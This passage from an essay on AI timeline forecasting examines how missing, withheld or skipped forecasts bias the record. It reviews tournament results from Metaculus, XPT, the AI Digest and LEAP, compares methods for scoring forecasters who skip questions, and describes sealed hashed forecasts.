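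A collector can notice when a forecaster who used to publish regularly stops. Financial researchers have used such missing forecasts to detect bad news about companies. McNichols and O'Brien found that analysts tend to drop companies they think badly of. Scherbina (2008), in *Suppressed Negative Information and Future Underperformance*, later measured the share of a company's analysts who had stopped revising their annual earnings forecasts. When that share was higher, the company's earnings were more likely to disappoint and its share price tended to fall when it announced them.

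Analysts who publish nothing may be deliberately silent or just busy, and Shi and Yang (2024), in *The Truth of Silence*, tried to distinguish the two in China. For each company, they calculated the average time since the brokerage firms following it had last published a report on it. The stocks with the most recent reports returned 0.71% a month, while those with the longest silences lost 0.28%. Only 0.13% of reports were negative, so silence was one of the few signs of a bad opinion.

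Chinese companies must disclose visits by analysts, so Shi and Yang could identify companies that analysts had visited without publishing a report. Among these, the gap between the two groups of stocks was 1.08 percentage points a month, compared with 0.95 points where no analyst had visited. Lack of attention therefore can't explain the whole effect, since some analysts examined companies closely and still published nothing. But visits don't explain most of the effect either, since the gap was nearly as large without them.

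A collector of AI timelines could record when each person last confirmed or revised a forecast, and note who had stopped. Stopping would be easiest to detect among people who have promised regular updates, such as Brooks, who said he would review his predictions every January. The record would provide no information about the 70 people in the example who never published.

It would also be hard to interpret a forecaster's silence. Financial researchers know that analysts have reasons to hide bad news, and they can check their interpretation of an analyst's silence against the next earnings report. Someone who stops updating an AI timeline may have moved to a later date and lost interest, moved to an earlier one and become worried about saying so, or taken a job that requires secrecy. A collector could interview a sample of the forecasters who went quiet. Until then, it would be safer to treat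 their current views as unknown and widen the bounds than to guess which way they had moved.

Interviews, like any other correction for missing timelines, could establish what the silent forecasters believe but not whether they are right. Suppose a collector recovers the exact median of 2045 for the 100 forecasters, and human-level AI then arrives in 2031. The uncorrected median of 2030 would be off by one year and the corrected median by 14, even though only the corrected median described what the group believed.

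## What do records show when everyone must answer?

Tournaments and standing panels take away much of a forecaster's choice about what to publish. The organizers write the questions, collect everyone's answers by a set date, and publish the results whatever they are. Like other surveys, tournaments and panels record predictions that a milestone will come late or never, as well as predictions that it will come early. The fixed deadline also stops forecasters from later claiming a better forecast than the one they gave.

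Four such exercises have covered AI. Open Philanthropy commissioned one from Metaculus in 2019. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 and has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. The AI Digest, an online publication, collected forecasts for 2025.

| Exercise | Forecasters | Questions with outcomes | Errors about AI |
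|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus AI Progress tournament | Anyone who chose to answer | 69 of 111 by June 2023 | Too low on benchmarks, too high on computing power |
| XPT | 169 superforecasters and experts | 38 of 172 | Too low on benchmarks |
| AI Digest survey | 421 volunteers | 10 of 11 | Close on most benchmarks, too low on revenue |
| LEAP | Several hundred experts and superforecasters, plus the public | Very few so far | Too low on a coding benchmark |

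Participation in these exercises was voluntary, and participants could often skip questions. The results still come closer to a full record of a group's views than a collection of public statements does.

### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest recruited its 421 forecasters mainly through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reviewed their forecasts after the year ended. About three-quarters of the forecasters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040.

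Their median forecasts of the best benchmark scores in 2025 were fairly accurate:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research (1 = human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
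| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 25% while people were still forecasting. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before o3 and about 10% above it afterwards. Even in a survey with a common deadline, people who answer a few weeks apart may know different things.

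Forecasters did worse on questions about AI's effects. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Some participants gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but for revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained it.

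People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected such machines later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The first group's accuracy scores averaged −0.014 and the second's averaged +0.059, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time.

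A forecaster who expects AGI to arrive late can still predict high benchmark scores. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* with Ege Erdil, who has argued in public that AGI is decades away. They disagree largely about how much progress toward human-level AI a high benchmark score indicates. Someone with Erdil's view could forecast every benchmark correctly without providing any evidence about whether AGI is decades away.

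### The Metaculus tournament

The AI Progress tournament was separate from the one Metaculus ran with the AI Index. Its questions had horizons of six months to more than six years. The results below are for Metaculus's combined forecast when each question closed.

Across all 69 resolved questions, the combined forecast showed no bias toward fast or slow progress, because errors in opposite directions canceled out. Benchmark scores rose faster than forecast, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly. Forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but by no more than chance could explain. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that scientists mainly use for simulations, so they had little to do with AI.

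The forecasts also weren't very informative. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions with numerical answers. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site. Forecasts that looked further ahead weren't noticeably worse.

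Metaculus set the questions, but people chose which ones to answer, and each question drew between 25 and 100 forecasters. Someone who thought AI forecasts were pointless could skip the tournament, just as they could choose not to write a blog post.

### The 2022 tournament

The XPT's organizers recruited the participants and kept them working for four months. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Williams, in another post for the institute, counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Participants exchanged arguments in teams, and the organizers rewarded persuasive explanations, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

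The tournament is useful here because the two groups had different timelines. The median superforecaster expected an advanced AI system, one able to pass a long Turing test and three other tests, in 2060. The median expert expected it in 2046. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened:

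| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the group with later timelines underestimated it more. The Olympiad result should count for less than the others. Forecasters were asked when AI would win gold, so the question could resolve as early as 2025 only if AI had succeeded by then. Excluding that result, the averages are 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts, so the gap between the groups remains.

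Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The questions also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, where the experts' expectation of rapid change sometimes made their forecasts worse. For example, the median expert forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Someone who expects fast progress in every field will therefore seem to have good judgment about AI even while greatly overestimating progress in carbon capture.

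Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than the typical individual, by about one standard deviation, but didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

### The standing panel

LEAP sends its panel a new survey about once a month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff at policy research organizations. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

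In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that most of its panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's answer as 80%. LEAP also asked when this would happen, if it did. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster said 2047.

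Asking two questions lets people who think AGI will never arrive, or won't arrive this century, record that view, but quoting only the 2050 date leaves it out. Experts gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, both assuming AGI arrives before 2100. If we treat the medians as one person's beliefs, the unconditional chances are 80% of those figures, or 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. An even chance would then come in about 2057 rather than 2050.

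The panel's first testable forecasts were too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, but cautions that the test's problems change and later sets may be harder. A reader of that article pointed out that 33% meant five of 15 problems.

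In spring 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of the longest coding task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed and with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

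These early results are open to surprisingly-early bias, because a forecast of a record score can be proved too low at any time, but it can't be proved too high until the deadline. They may therefore make LEAP's experts look more cautious than they will turn out to be. The AI Digest survey doesn't have this problem, because all its questions covered the same year. Its median forecasts were too low on four of the five benchmarks, though only slightly on two of them.

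### How accurate would the withheld forecasts have been?

If people who expect slow progress and keep quiet are like the XPT superforecasters, their benchmark forecasts would mostly have been too low. Publishing them would have made the record more representative of opinion but less accurate about benchmark scores. Their forecasts on other subjects might have made the record more accurate, since the Metaculus crowd expected too much growth in computing power and research papers, and the AI Digest's forecasters expected too much public concern.

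The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI becomes more impressive as fast as short-timeline forecasters predict, but more useful only as fast as long-timeline forecasters predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 results largely support him, except possibly on revenue. Even a group with short timelines expected only about half the revenue AI companies earned, and a more skeptical group would probably have expected less.

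The early and late groups in the AI Digest survey scored equally, but this is little evidence about people with very long timelines. Half of the participants expected human-level machines after 2030, and about four-fifths of that half expected them by 2040. People who expect them around 2080 would have been rare in this survey, and theirs are the missing forecasts that matter most.

None of these results directly tests the forecast that AGI is far off. In the XPT, participants' accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-range risks, including the risk from AI. Someone whose unpublished benchmark forecasts were much too low might still be right that AGI is 50 years away, for instance if high benchmark scores don't lead to machines that can do most jobs.

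### Who is still missing?

People who refuse to join leave no answers. The AI Digest mostly reached people who already followed it, and LEAP and the XPT could include only people willing to spend hours on forecasting.

Participants also leave questions blank. Of the AI Digest's 421 forecasters, 380 answered the question about RE-Bench but only 317 answered the one about revenue. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) describes a tournament in which forecasters received $150 if they met a minimum level of participation, but even among the 100 most active, about 42% of the forecasts needed for one analysis were missing.

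The XPT had many more missing forecasts on AGI. Participants could forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare that AGI existed by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Hadshar reports that 27 to 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered, about a quarter of the 169 participants. Only five of those who answered were AI experts. The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance of such a declaration by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, which implies roughly 42% by 2070 if the probability rises steadily.

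In a survey after the tournament, the median chance of AGI by 2070 among 78 superforecasters was just 13%. Most of the difference may come from the definition, since the survey asked about AI that could cheaply replace all human labor or transform the economy as much. But this group was also more than twice as large as the one that answered the tournament question, and the people who had skipped that question may have been more skeptical. The superforecasters' answers to the survey were also not very consistent. About 26% gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, while 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, by the end of 2072.

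Researchers can use software to estimate missing answers from the answers people gave. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) tested several such methods, including language models, on opinion surveys. When the chance of a missing answer depended on the answer itself, every method that learned from the observed answers reproduced their bias. If skeptics skip questions about AGI because they are skeptics, filling in a collection of timelines this way will reproduce the bias caused by their missing answers.

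### How to score people who skip questions

Gaps affect individual scores as well as the range of opinion. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains why forecasters who answer the same questions are easy to compare. If an event's true probability is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected Brier score is:

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first part measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second measures how wrong the forecaster is. The first part is the same for everyone who answers the question, so it cancels out when we compare two forecasters, even though nobody knows *p*. It doesn't cancel if they answer different questions, because even a perfect forecaster can expect a score of 0.25 on an event with even odds but 0.09 on one with a 10% chance.

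In this invented example, three people could forecast four AI milestones, but Lena skipped the two hardest:

| | A (happened) | B (did not) | C (happened) | D (did not) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 90% | 10% | 60% | 50% |
| Omar | 80% | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Lena | 80% | 20% | Skipped | Skipped |

Lena and Omar gave identical answers to the questions they both answered, and Nadia beat them on both. The score that Lena deserves for C and D is unknown, and each method fills the gap differently. Lower is better in every row:

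| Method | Nadia | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score on questions answered | 0.108 | 0.233 | 0.040 |
| Gaps filled with the group's average forecast | 0.108 | 0.233 | 0.173 |
| Average difference from the others' scores | −0.125 | +0.118 | +0.015 |
| The same difference, multiplied by coverage | −0.125 | +0.118 | +0.008 |
| Skill and difficulty estimated together | 0.108 | 0.233 | 0.185 |

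Lena ranks first in the first row because she avoided the hard questions. One way to prevent this is to drop anyone who skipped a question, which *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) calls the complete case approach. That would remove Lena, and if long-timeline forecasters skip more questions, it would also remove more of them.

**Filling gaps with a group average.** Nadia and Omar's forecasts averaged 50% for C and 60% for D. Giving Lena those averages moves her to second place. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a test of AI systems as forecasters, uses a similar rule. A system with no forecast for a question gets the crowd's forecast if the question came from a prediction market and 50% if it was generated from a dataset.

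The weakness is that a poor forecaster can gain by skipping questions, because the crowd is usually better than its members, as it was in the XPT. If Omar had skipped C and D too, he would have received Nadia's forecasts, and his score would have improved from 0.233 to 0.123. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) avoids part of this problem by giving people an average score for questions they skipped, instead of the score of the average forecast. Omar would still gain by skipping under that rule, because he is worse than average.

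When a question stays open for months, whoever collects the forecasts can treat each person's last answer as their current one. This stops forecasters from abandoning a prediction as soon as it looks bad. It also lets someone answer 5% to a long list of unlikely events, never return, and get a good score for every day that nothing happens.

The assumption that a forecaster's last timeline still holds can be badly wrong. A collector who carried Karnofsky's 2021 forecast forward to late 2025 would have misstated his view by about 29 years. Economists also have to deal with missing forecasts. Bürgi compared ways to fill gaps in forecasts of American growth, inflation and unemployment, and found that neither carrying the previous value forward nor leaving the gap performed particularly well.

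**Scoring against others on the same question.** The third row of the table shows scores after subtracting the average score of the other people who answered the same question. Lena no longer benefits from choosing easy questions, since everyone did well on those. But she still ranks above Omar, even though they differ only in that he attempted C and D.

Averaging relative scores can also discourage good forecasters from answering. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster who wants the best average should skip any question on which they expect to beat the crowd by less than they usually do. Suppose everyone else gives a fifth milestone a 5% chance, and Nadia knows it won't happen. Her perfect answer beats theirs by only 0.0025, so her average worsens from −0.125 to about −0.101. Summing the differences instead of averaging them solves this, because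 her total improves from −0.500 to −0.5025.

When everyone faces the same list, multiplying the average difference by coverage, the share of questions answered, has the same effect as adding up the differences. It pulls the scores of people who answer few questions toward zero, the score for average performance. Nadia then no longer has a reason to skip easy questions, but Omar still has a reason to skip hard ones. If he answered only A and B, his score would improve from +0.118 to +0.008.

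Platforms can require forecasters to answer a minimum share of questions. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, notes that models need forecasts on at least 95% of questions to appear on the benchmark's leaderboard. A system could meet such a rule by copying the market price wherever it has no forecast of its own. One ForecastBench entry, included as a baseline, copies the market price on every market question.

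Relative scores also can't reveal an error that everyone shares, a limitation that matters for AI. If every member of a panel expects a benchmark score of 14% and the result is 33%, they all get a relative score of zero.

Examiners use item response models to compare students who have taken different tests. The models estimate each student's skill and each question's difficulty together, by finding the values that best explain all the answers. In 2017, two groups adapted this approach to forecasting tournaments. Bo and colleagues linked it to proper scoring rules, while Merkle and colleagues examined whether a person's choice of questions is a clue to their skill.

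The last row of the table uses a much simpler version of these models. It treats each Brier score as the question's difficulty plus a fixed amount for the forecaster, and chooses the values that fit best. It estimates that Lena would have averaged 0.185 if she had answered every question. This puts her ahead of Omar because the model assumes the gap between two people is the same on every question, while in the example Nadia's lead over Omar is much larger on the hard ones. A fuller model lets questions differ in how strongly they separate good forecasters from bad, and could place Lena closer to Omar.

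Even a full model can compare forecasters only if the questions they answered overlap. If short-timeline forecasters answered only questions about benchmarks and long-timeline forecasters only questions about the economy, no one could calculate whether one group was more skilled or had easier questions. ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty to compare AI systems with superforecasters who answered other questions in 2024. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) argues that this comparison is partly an extrapolation. That is correct, though Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

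Forecasters can also exploit these models, which usually assume that people skip questions for reasons unrelated to how well they would have done. Someone who answers only when they have inside knowledge will appear to have great general skill. Giving each forecaster a single skill level may also be wrong for AI, because people who forecast benchmarks well may be poor judges of how quickly companies will adopt the technology.

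### When the panel's members change

A standing panel's overall forecast can change because its membership changes, even if nobody revises a forecast. If half of a 100-person panel expects AGI in 2035 and half in 2065, and 20 of the people with late dates lose interest and leave, the share expecting AGI in 2035 rises from 50% to 62.5% and the median falls to 2035.

Engelberg and colleagues found the same problem in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Bürgi notes that individual forecasters are also hard to compare because they join, leave and sometimes don't respond.

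LEAP dealt with this by following the same people, so turnover can't explain the rise in their forecasts. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The averages hide changes in both directions. Of those who took part both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one point, 11% lowered it by more than one point, and the rest changed it by one point or less. The comparison also can't show how the views of people who dropped out changed. If the skeptics who dropped out had become more skeptical, the original panel's forecasts may have risen less than these figures suggest.

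### Sealed forecasts

Some people can't join a public panel because of confidentiality or because they think an early date would do harm. They could record a forecast without revealing it by publishing only its cryptographic hash, a short code that lets anyone check the text later. If the text is just a year, anyone could discover it by computing the code for every year from 2026 to 2200 and seeing which one matches. Adding a long random phrase to the text prevents this. The forecaster also needs to post the code somewhere that records a date they can't change.

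A seal proves that a forecast existed on a given date, but the holder still chooses whether to open it. That choice can make the public record misleading even if each person seals only one forecast per question. If 1,000 people guess at random on five yes-or-no questions, about 31 will get all five right. If only those 31 open their seals, readers will see 31 perfect records and no failures.

A journal or forecasting platform could limit selective publication by holding sealed forecasts. It would accept one per person on each question, publish how many it held, and open them all on a date fixed in advance. If some forecasters had to keep the text themselves, whoever collects the forecasts could give every unopened one the worst possible Brier score of 1, so that nobody would gain by hiding a mistake. This rule would be harsh on people who still had reasons for secrecy on that date.

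The curves that Ord and his colleagues drew in 2017 were sealed less strictly, because he could have kept them private if they had turned out to be inaccurate. A custodian instructed to publish them in 2025 would have removed that choice.
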